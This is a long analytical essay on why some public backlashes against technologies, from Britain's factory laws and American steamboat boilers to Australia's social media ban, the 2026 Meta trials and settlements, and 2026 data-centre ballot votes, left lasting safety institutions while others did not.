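Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It covers platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and it punishes companies but not children or parents. In January the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or inactive. Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 accounts by December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

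Surveys of children show a much smaller change. The regulator found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent in December to 42.1 percent in March (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). The share who used the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or made new ones. In June, university researchers found that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, some through shared accounts (Australian Herald, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*).

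There was little sign that children were moving to other services. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22 percent of children were on Pinterest, but their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly. So many children were still on the restricted platforms that few had a reason to look for an alternative.

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government compared the ban to drinking-age laws. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since minimum drinking ages reduce drinking even though many teenagers evade them. But a shop assistant can ask for identification at every sale, while platforms mostly estimate age from a user's behaviour or face. Face-scanning software can easily be wrong by a year or more, so it is least reliable for the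 14- and 15-year-olds who most want accounts.

The regulator blamed the platforms' weak age checks and was still investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube at the end of July. The government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, which would still be small for companies of this size. In November the government's lawyers defended the ban against a challenge by the message-board site Reddit, telling Australia's highest court that the ban was a modest limit on political expression.

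Other governments acted before the results were known. Denmark and Malaysia announced similar limits in November 2025, and France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15 in January 2026. Singapore has considered daily time limits for teenagers instead.

The Australian law has a regulator to enforce it. But if the regulator can't make the platforms improve their age checks, the ban will become symbolic in practice, as Britain's factory law of 1802 did.

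### Why the health effects are hard to measure

It is harder to show that social media causes depression than that a boiler explosion killed the people nearby, because depression has many causes. Researchers have to look for a change in average levels of depression, and that change may be too small to detect.

Australia's ban reduced the share of children using social media platforms by 4.4 percentage points in three months. If leaving them improves a child's wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for the adults in Allcott's experiment, the average gain across all children would be about 0.004 standard deviations. The regulator surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Two separate surveys of that size can't reliably detect a change much smaller than 0.06 standard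 deviations. Detecting a change of 0.004 would take about a million children in each survey. Following the same children over time would reduce that number, but it would still be far more than 4,000.

If the ban had removed every child from the platforms, the average gain would be nearly 0.08, which surveys of this size could detect. Finding no change in Australia would therefore be better evidence about how many children evaded the ban than about whether social media is harmful. The benefit might also be larger than in the experiment if children gain more when their friends leave too.

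An improvement in adolescent mental health would be just as hard to attribute to the new limits. In the United States, the share of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024, before most of those limits existed. If the government had banned social media for children in 2021, it would probably have credited the ban with the decline.

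Regulators could learn more by tracking narrower hazards. Meta's own researchers estimated in 2022 that 7.4 percent of teenage Instagram users were on it at times that probably cut into their sleep. In 2019 they found that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes, belonged to teenagers. Both figures should fall quickly if a safety measure works. Recommending fewer teenagers to groomers would be valuable whatever researchers conclude about depression. But companies hold such data, and the public learned these figures only because a state sued.

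### Duties of care in Britain and the European Union

A duty of care is a legal obligation to assess and reduce foreseeable harm to users. Lorna Woods and William Perrin, who developed the idea for social media at the Carnegie UK Trust, drew partly on the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, the law that absorbed Britain's factory inspectorate. The government proposed such a duty in April 2019, three months after Ian Russell first spoke publicly about Instagram's part in his daughter's death. Officials were already working on a law before he spoke out, so his campaign probably did more to strengthen its protections for children than to start it.

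Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and most of its safety duties took effect in 2025. For example, a service that recommends posts to children has to assess how likely its algorithm is to show them material that encourages self-harm, then change the algorithm to keep such posts out. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand internal documents and data, and executives can face prosecution if their company withholds them. These powers matter because officials with access can find out why a law is failing, as the first factory inspectors discovered. Large companies pay fees that fund Ofcom's work under the act.

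The UK's Online Safety Act treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice as complying with its duties. This helps small firms but gives large ones less reason to deal with dangers the codes leave out.

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each must assess the risks its design creates, including risks to children, and have an independent auditor check its compliance every year. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the American law of 1838, but unlike in that system, a regulator oversees the auditors and can investigate for itself. Approved researchers can also request internal data. This could eventually help resolve the dispute over social media's effects on mental health, since many studies have relied on teenagers'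 own estimates of their screen time.

Enforcement started slowly. By the end of 2025 Ofcom had fined three providers under the new duties: the message board 4chan, a website for making fake nude images, and a company that runs pornography sites. The largest fine was £1 million, and 4chan refused to pay its own. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating a larger company, X (formerly Twitter), after people used its chatbot to make sexualised images.

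The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, more than two years after the act's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. It fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. By then the Commission had also accepted binding promises in three cases. In one of them, TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, less than four months after the investigation began. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless feed and autoplay were illegally addictive, which TikTok disputed. The Straits Times reports that the EU has also accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements.

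Ofcom and the Commission meet most of the tests for a safety institution because they have staff, money, access to information and power over companies. Neither has yet shown that children are safer. The TikTok case is the best sign so far, since the regulator did not have to prove that a feature designed to keep people watching had made anyone ill before removing it.

Britain's Act also requires age checks for pornography and for material that encourages suicide or eating disorders. When the checks began in July 2025, the number of people using VPN apps, which can make a phone appear to be in another country, roughly doubled within weeks. The checks also create a risk of data theft. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos, which a contractor had handled for age disputes. A determined 15-year-old can get around the checks,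 so they may do little to protect older teenagers. They probably do more for younger children who would otherwise come across the material by accident.

### Why American platforms were hard to sue

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because it moderated its message boards. A company that removed some bad posts therefore risked becoming responsible for all the others. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. Courts read the law broadly, so platforms usually escaped liability even if they knew about a harmful post and left it up.

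Lawyers got around this by suing over the design of the product. Snapchat once had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving, and in 2017 three young men died in a high-speed crash in Wisconsin shortly after one of them had opened it. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed because the claim was about Snapchat's own product, not about anyone's post. Crash researchers had made a similar shift decades earlier, from blaming careless drivers to studying the design of car parts such as the steering column.

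The approach suited complaints about addictive features, because only the company decides to make videos play automatically. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that thousands of such cases have joined a single federal proceeding since 2022.

### The 2026 trials

A 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley brought the first of these cases to reach a verdict. By her account, she got hooked on social media in childhood and her mental health suffered for it. TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's owner, settled before the trial. In March a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by the remaining defendants, Meta and Google's YouTube, was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The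 judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but 3,000 such awards would total $18 billion, so the appeals matter far more than the sum in this case. Throughout the trial, the companies' lawyers questioned whether the evidence was really about users' posts, which Section 230 protects.

New Mexico's case against Meta relied on consumer protection law, so the state could win without establishing how much social media affects depression, and the jury did not have to decide how many children had become ill. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

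In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid also ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that damages the whole community. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and education. IAPP's *A view from DC* compares this to paying for an environmental clean-up rather than punishing the polluter. The judge also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month and required warnings on the platforms. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that these changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal.

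The combined $942 million is less than a week's profit for Meta, which made about $60 billion in 2025. Its share price fell by less than half a percent after the August ruling, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

Eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a jury in a separate New Mexico case found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about its investigation of app developers after the scandal (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The resulting judgment was $25 billion, according to Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026). That is about five months of Meta's profit, and investors would find it much harder to ignore if it survives.

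### Meta's settlement with the states

A third trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August and ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A federal judge approved the agreement within hours. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, while Florida refused to join and accused the others of settling for "peanuts".

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the design changes in the settlement. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.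 An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

These changes are more substantial than Meta's earlier voluntary tools. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting a "Take a Break" feature that few teenagers used. A default that teenagers can't switch off is likely to affect many more of them. It also avoids the kind of anger that ended the car ignition interlock in 1974, because it restricts people who can't vote and lets their parents overrule it.

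The settlement leaves the endless feed in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Its protections also depend on whether Meta can tell who is under 18. If it can't, teenagers will evade the time limits, as Australians under 16 have evaded the ban.

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, an average of about 2 percent of its 2025 profit per year. If competitors accept similar terms, it will pay up to $5 billion more, and its own limits will tighten to one hour a day, with a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals. Meta has an obvious reason to want those rules, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could otherwise move to TikTok.

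TikTok then agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million upfront and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with the company. Keller considers TikTok's promises on product design weak compared with Meta's. With the conditional payment, a state that accepts weak terms early can receive more money if others follow, which could work against children's safety.

Keller's most serious objection is that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents states from passing many of the rules they want, and a settlement lets them get similar results without a law. Users whose access to information changes, including teenagers, had no say in the terms and no good opportunity to challenge them. Defenders could answer that Congress has left the states few alternatives. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Sacha Haworth,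 who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, says in The Journal that only Congress can make the protections permanent and extend them to every platform.

The auditor could become something like an inspectorate for one company, but it is too early to tell. It will need to publish enough for outsiders to judge its work, and the states will have to stay attentive after most of the money has arrived. The agreement does not end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts. The privacy group EPIC counts thousands of them, and many depend on whether appeal courts accept that a platform's design is separate from what its users post.

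## Why some reactions left lasting institutions and others did not

Nearly all of the nine backlashes changed something, but only some of the changes reduced a hazard, and only some lasted.

| Case | Trigger | Demand | Organisers | Result | Powers and staff | Measured effect on the hazard | Survives? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Machine breaking, England** | Wage cuts, lost winter work | Fair pay, apprenticeship rules, no threshing machines | Knitters, croppers, farm labourers | Repression, and a pause in threshing by machine | None | No safety hazard at issue | No |
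| **Factory laws, Britain** | Reports of children's working conditions | Ten-hour day | Short Time Committees, Tory politicians | Inspectorate | Four inspectors in 1833, with rights of entry | Shorter hours for children, injuries unknown | Yes, in the Health and Safety Executive |
| **Steam boilers, US** | Steamboat explosions, then Brockton | Inspection, licensing | Engineers, some owners, insurers | Weak law, strong law, engineering code | From 1852, salaried inspectors who could order repairs | Explosion rate about 65% lower under the 1852 Act | Yes |
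| **Motor cars, US** | Pedestrian deaths in the 1920s, a scandal in 1966 | Speed governors, later safer cars | Safety councils, later Nader and senators | Blame for pedestrians, later a federal agency | Standards and recalls | Deaths per mile down about 80% since 1966, partly because of the standards | Yes |
| **Nuclear power, US** | Doubts about emergency cooling, then Three Mile Island | Independent regulation, or no plants | Scientists, local groups, environmentalists | Separate regulator, industry institute | Licensing, resident inspectors, peer review | Fewer automatic shutdowns, meltdown risk too rare to measure | Yes, under political pressure |
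| **Nuclear power, Germany and Japan** | Wyhl, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Closure in Germany, a trustworthy regulator in Japan | Farmers and Greens, Japanese opposition parties | Phase-out in Germany, new regulator in Japan | Japan's regulator can refuse restarts | Germany: no meltdown risk but more coal pollution. Japan: probably safer | Yes, with one power lost in Japan |
| **Gene splicing, US** | Scientists' own warning | Containment | Biologists, Cambridge residents | National guidelines, city ordinance | Loss of grants, city inspections | No known public health crisis, but the risk was probably small | Yes, under revision |
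| **Modified crops, Europe** | BSE, unlabelled soybeans | No modified food, or labels | Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth | Moratorium, then approval rules and labels | Scientific authority that advises, governments that vote | Little known illness to prevent | Yes, looser for edited plants from 2028 |
| **Social media** | Data scandal, leaked documents, children's deaths | Age limits, duties of care | Bereaved parents, campaigners, state lawyers | Age limits, duties of care, settlements | Fines, access to documents | No health effect shown yet | Too early to say |

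No single cause explains every row. Officials' rights to enter premises and demand information come closest, and the size of the protest does worst.

### Anger and accidents

The Swing riots left no safety institution, and France built its reactors despite what was then the most active anti-nuclear movement in Europe. By contrast, eleven biologists started a system of laboratory review that has lasted half a century. A small campaign can also halt work on a technology. Harrison describes how Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, wrote an open letter against a Harvard project to test equipment for cooling the planet with reflective particles. The project's advisory committee put the test on hold about a month later.

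Large protests did help determine whether governments acted at all, as the Short Time Committees did in 1833.

The theory that lasting institutions follow focusing events, such as major accidents, fits more of the cases, including Brockton, Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But no single accident preceded the Factory Act of 1833, the split of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 or the gene-splicing guidelines of 1976. BSE, the scandal that did much to discredit European food regulators, had nothing to do with genetic engineering. French nuclear policy changed little after Chernobyl.

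Researchers studying other crises have found similar exceptions. The book *Policy Shock* contains ten case studies of how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In its final chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy led to no significant change in regulation. The American programme against acid rain, however, began in 1990 without a crisis.

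In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), the historian Edward Balleisen listed factors that seem to separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. They include the severity of the harm, clear villains and victims, repeated crises, how much the government had already invested in reforms that others had blocked, and whether people feel that the crisis has implications for them. This last factor helps to explain why an accident in Japan could close reactors in Germany.

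Blocked reforms were crucial to the American drug law of 1938. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The next year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review the safety of drugs before companies sold them. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the term "tragedy narrative" for accounts in which a disaster simply causes a law, and argue that scholars have repeated this narrative much more often than they have tested it.

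Daniel Carpenter took the argument further in a 2010 book, which a former FDA employee reviewed in Asterisk. The FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time before the deaths. Newspapers gave the deaths limited coverage until a government report highlighted that of a young white girl. The reviewer says the papers had neglected the story because most victims were African-American men. That may be overstated, since a third of the dead were children, but the argument about the FDA's role doesn't depend on it.

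The legislative record supports Carpenter. A senator introduced the first version of the bill in 1933, and Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some new law. The bill's supporters spent five years fighting attempts to remove the provisions they considered essential. The elixir deaths came four years into that fight, so they probably affected how strong the law was more than whether it passed.

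In 1962 the FDA's allies used publicity more deliberately. While a bill to strengthen drug regulation was stuck in Congress, a Senate subcommittee leaked a story to the *Washington Post* about Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. The publicity was enough to get the bill through Congress within about three months, even though the United States had largely avoided the disaster.

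The factory inspector Leonard Horner played a part before the Factory Act of 1844 similar to the one senators played before the car safety law of 1966. Wilson's political entrepreneur can therefore be a civil servant. This gives an existing agency an advantage over a protest movement, because the agency can keep a proposal ready for years.

### What people asked for

Campaigns for safer use seem more likely to leave a safety institution than campaigns for abolition. The factory, boiler and gene-splicing cases fit this pattern, as does the 1966 car campaign. Germany also fits, since the movement there sought to close reactors and eventually succeeded.

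Legislators can enact something quite different from what protesters demand, especially when other groups have their own reasons to want a law. Luddite knitters mostly wanted rules on how employers used machines, but the government sent soldiers to suppress them. Many opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe wanted a complete ban, but they ended up with one of the world's most detailed approval systems. Some opponents of American nuclear reactors wanted to stop construction, and Congress responded by creating a new regulator that companies also supported.

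Who has to change their behaviour may matter more. Cincinnati's speed governor and the ignition interlock were both meant to make car use safer, but they targeted ordinary drivers, who rejected them. Factory law, boiler inspection and the first federal car standards put most of the burden on owners and manufacturers. Australia's social media age limit falls in between, because companies have the legal duty but children lose access to something they want.

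Reactions are more likely to leave lasting institutions if a technical remedy is ready when politicians want to act, as one was for cars in 1966 and gene splicing in 1976. Social media companies have no equally reliable way to check a teenager's age. But even a good remedy can be defeated, as the fencing of mill shafts was in 1856.

### Who was still interested ten years later

The fencing dispute suggests that a safety law needs a group that will defend it after the public loses interest. Skilled engineers defended boiler rules, as did insurers on land. An insurer also backs the American nuclear industry's institute.

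Insurers help make a technology safer only if they bear the risk. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, reports the historian Louis Hunter's finding that by 1842 underwriters had stopped covering steamboat losses from boiler explosions. After that, they had no financial reason to demand safer boilers, which left the job to engineers and the government.

The British factory inspectorate is the main exception. It outlived the Short Time Committees, partly because the inspectors kept producing evidence for new laws, but it lost the fencing rule. The American car agency also outlived the public anger of 1966, but it shifted from setting demanding standards to pursuing recalls. These cases suggest that a safety body can survive without organised supporters but may have to give up its most expensive demands.

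Companies can be part of that constituency if they gain from common rules, as boiler makers and Cambridge biotechnology firms did. According to Mashaw, owners of steamboats exempt from inspection began asking for it after 1852. His evidence comes from the inspectors' own annual reports, which tended to be optimistic.

Industry support for a rule is an ambiguous sign, though, since American food companies also backed the weak "bioengineered" label. Companies' motives are a better sign, because they may want a rule to bind their competitors or to replace something stricter. Meta may have wanted its settlement with the states for both reasons.

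### Access, independence and counting the harm

British laws on mills and workshops achieved little until salaried inspectors were responsible for enforcing them. Similarly, nobody checked whether American gene therapy researchers reported side effects as required, and they mostly ignored the requirement.

This result is partly true by definition, because access to information is part of what makes a body a safety institution. The more useful evidence is that similar rules on the same hazard worked better once someone had the power and time to check. Access also lets a body improve the law it enforces, as the factory inspectors did.

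Access to information is not enough if the regulator doesn't want to act on it. The Atomic Energy Commission and Japan's former nuclear regulator both knew about serious dangers and did too little about them. Both had a conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, so separating the two jobs addressed a real weakness.

Separating the regulation of a technology from its promotion has a mixed record elsewhere. NIH both funded and policed gene splicing without a known disaster, though the hazard was probably small. The American nuclear regulator had been independent for more than 25 years when it acted too slowly at Davis-Besse. Separation seems most important where the hazard is large and the government badly wants the technology, but politicians are also tempted to undo it under those conditions, as Japan partly did in 2023.

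Harms that people could count, and so could not easily deny, did not always lead to stronger institutions. They did for boilers, but not for cars in the 1920s, because the industry used the death statistics to blame pedestrians. Nuclear power has strong regulators in several countries even though no one can measure the yearly risk of a meltdown.

People can misjudge what caused an improvement even when the count is good. In National Safety Council figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues, American car deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18.2 in the mid-1920s to 6.0 in 1957. The rate then hardly moved, reaching 5.5 in 1967, before dropping to about 3.4 in 1977. The sudden improvement after the 1966 Act makes the new standards appear highly successful.

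Most of that drop must have had other causes. Americans drove about 1.5 trillion miles in 1977, so at the 1967 death rate per mile, roughly 30,000 more people would have died that year. Yet the agency estimated that its standards had saved fewer than 17,000 lives in total by the end of 1983. Better roads and the lower national speed limit introduced in 1974 probably account for much of the rest.

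### One hazard, two laws

The two American steamboat laws allow a closer test because they applied to similar boats on the same rivers. Public anger and terrible accidents preceded both laws, and a technical remedy was available each time. Mashaw shows that the Franklin Institute's general report had offered Congress a bill with all the technological provisions that became law in 1852. None of these three causes can therefore explain why the first law failed and the second worked.

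Whether a reaction left a lasting institution depended mostly on how the law set up inspection. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, collected complaints about the 1838 Act from customs officers and others. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. The same person had to inspect both the hull and the boiler, though hardly anyone understood both, so an owner with a bad boiler could look for an inspector who knew only about hulls. Boats also passed through many districts, so owners could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors who needed the $5 fee had a reason to be lenient.

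The threat of punishment did not make up for weak inspections. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness, and six of the nine people convicted in the Act's first decade had all or part of their penalties cancelled. Burke also heard that the rule treating any explosion as evidence of negligence had driven responsible owners out of the business, which would have left the boats to less responsible ones.

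Congress had also written technical instructions into the 1838 Act and got some of them wrong. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, but opening it by hand could apparently cause an explosion in some conditions. The Act also required iron rods or chains for steering instead of hemp rope, which can burn. The rods and chains made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

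The 1852 Act's salaries ended the competition for fees, and other provisions corrected most of the remaining faults:

- Different people inspected hulls and boilers.
- Inspectors in one district could not change repairs that another district had ordered, which made it harder for owners to shop around.
- Inspectors could withdraw a licence without waiting for a jury, but they had to give written reasons and allow an appeal.
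- The supervising inspectors could write new rules themselves. They soon banned inflatable life preservers, for example.

Burke wanted engineers to be licensed, but otherwise he preferred larger damages and pressure from insurers. Congress went further and created a body that inspected 1,122 steamers in 1856 and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

Officials soon had impressive results to report. They counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, which exaggerated. In the late 1850s newspapers were still reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors. Langlois and colleagues used corrected records of explosions on the western rivers, which give a more reliable comparison:

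| Years | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1848–52 | 14 | 180 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 6 | 46 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 6 | 115 | 42 |

Explosions stayed at about six a year but killed more people after 1857, so deaths in the Act's first five years make its effect look larger than it was. The risk per mile in 1858–60 was still less than half of what it had been before the Act, though part of that drop is explained by the fact that risk was already falling.

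Freight boats stayed under the old inspection system, so comparing them with passenger boats after 1852 would test the Act better, but Langlois and colleagues' figures don't separate the two. Enforcement also varied by place. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that inspectors in New York had not been strict enough with owners under the new Act.

The fourteen years of experience between the laws also helped. British factory law developed similarly after 1802, and Balleisen observes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. A weak first law can lead to a strong system if someone records why it fails, but it can also stay weak, as the American food label has so far.

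### Technologies that societies held back

The conditions for stopping a technology differ from those for making it safer. AI Impacts, which studies the future of artificial intelligence, summarises three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). The studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

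AI Impacts found that social norms were most powerful when enforceable rules backed them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission, for example, would risk both a fine and its standing with doctors. It also found that scientists had particular influence early on. Geoengineering research was close to taboo until the editor of a major climate journal discussed it publicly, after which the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. The gene-splicing pause fits this finding, since a few respected biologists could stop experiments that hardly anyone had started.

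According to the summary, halts also last partly because people blame regulators who approve something harmful but rarely blame them for rejecting something useful. This helps explain why European governments so often fail to agree on approving a genetically modified crop, even when their scientific authority has found no problem. The incentive to reject is sometimes weaker. Germany kept its last reactors open for a few extra months when gas was short, because politicians expected voters to blame them for an energy shortage.

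A halt can also prevent people from learning how to use a technology safely. Small experiments are one way to find out whether geoengineering is safe, but opponents object to them because nobody has shown that it is. AI Impacts similarly argues that builders who complete fewer nuclear reactors learn less about building them cheaply and safely. Its claim that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive is overstated, because regulation was only one cause of the increase.

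How much societies gave up is also uncertain. The summary says that challenge trials might have saved "many thousands" of lives during the Covid-19 pandemic, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the number at 100,000 to a million. AI Impacts is most unsure about who would have benefited. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps everyone a little, so no company can collect most of its value. Stopping a technology is easier when nobody powerful loses much. The first genetically modified crops also fit this pattern, because European shoppers and supermarkets could easily do without them.

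AI Impacts asked whether societies held a technology back, not whether people became safer. Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors would count as holding the technology back, but it probably failed to make people safer, at least in the 2010s, because of coal pollution.

### How much nine cases can show

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of the nine causes proposed here. If each cause is either present or absent, the causes can combine in 512 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of those combinations. The causes also overlap. Steamboat engineers, for instance, were a lasting constituency, supplied technical knowledge and gained from licensing, so we can't tell from their success which of these mattered most.

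The result also depends on what counts as one case. Counting the steamboat laws and the boiler code as three cases would make technical remedies and professional associations look more important. Splitting the car case in two would add a clear failure and make public anger look less influential.

All nine cases are famous, and most come from rich democracies with courts, newspapers and competitive elections. Even England in the 1810s had a Parliament that workers could petition. We can therefore learn little from them about backlashes in authoritarian or poor countries. In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen and colleagues deliberately chose crises that regulatory change usually followed. That choice suits a study of how change happens, but it means the book can't show how often crises lead to no regulatory change. AI Impacts lists eleven more kinds of technology that societies may have held back,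 including fracking and airships, but has not investigated them.

American states made boiler inspection compulsory at different times over about a century. Researchers could therefore avoid some of these problems by comparing injuries in states that had a law with injuries in states that did not yet have one, including states where a bad explosion had not led to a law.

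## What the record implies for the opposition to AI

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Stanciuc reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) that voters sided against the data centres in all but one. Few earlier movements won as much in one day. But rejecting a data centre does not make the AI systems that would have run in it any safer, and many of the opposition's wins so far are of this kind.

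### How people feel about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five national surveys that recruited people at random, and all five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the first group was about twice as large as the second. Concern is common in both parties, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited.

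The share of people who worry that AI could cause human extinction depends on how the question is asked. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll that asked people to rate each risk, and only 33 percent rated the risk of human extinction high. More people rated the risk high for hacking (73 percent), the loss of many jobs (65 percent) and growing inequality (54 percent).

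Sixty-four percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Americans would rather slow its development than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. In the October poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but only 49 percent called it bad for them personally. Opinion is more favorable elsewhere. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025.

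### Data centres, elections and attacks

The anger has had its largest effect on construction. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the next three months.

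These totals include delays, some of which may last only a few months. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a stricter count, by the research firm Relae, of projects that stopped altogether. Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

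Some places now restrict data centres before anyone proposes to build one. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium until 2031 because of its limited water supply, although no developer had a specific project there (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). In July New York became the first state to stop issuing permits for very large data centres, for up to a year. Texas halted permits in September under its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who then lost to a Democrat who wants a longer pause. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the new governors of Georgia and Ohio have also promised moratoria.

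In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure probably overstates the effect, because a voter can call several issues major, and Democrats did well in many races that year for other reasons. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue decided elections. The votes on local measures are better evidence because they mostly concerned one issue, though they were held where opponents had already organised.

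Supporters of the industry spent heavily on the elections. Donors to Leading the Future, the largest network of pro-AI campaign groups, include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The network and its rival Public First, which favours regulation, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill, and he lost.

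The network's side did worse in November. The AI groups lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But the general election was a poor test of what their money can do, because only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losers, but the cryptocurrency industry accounted for $170 million of their combined $250 million in spending.

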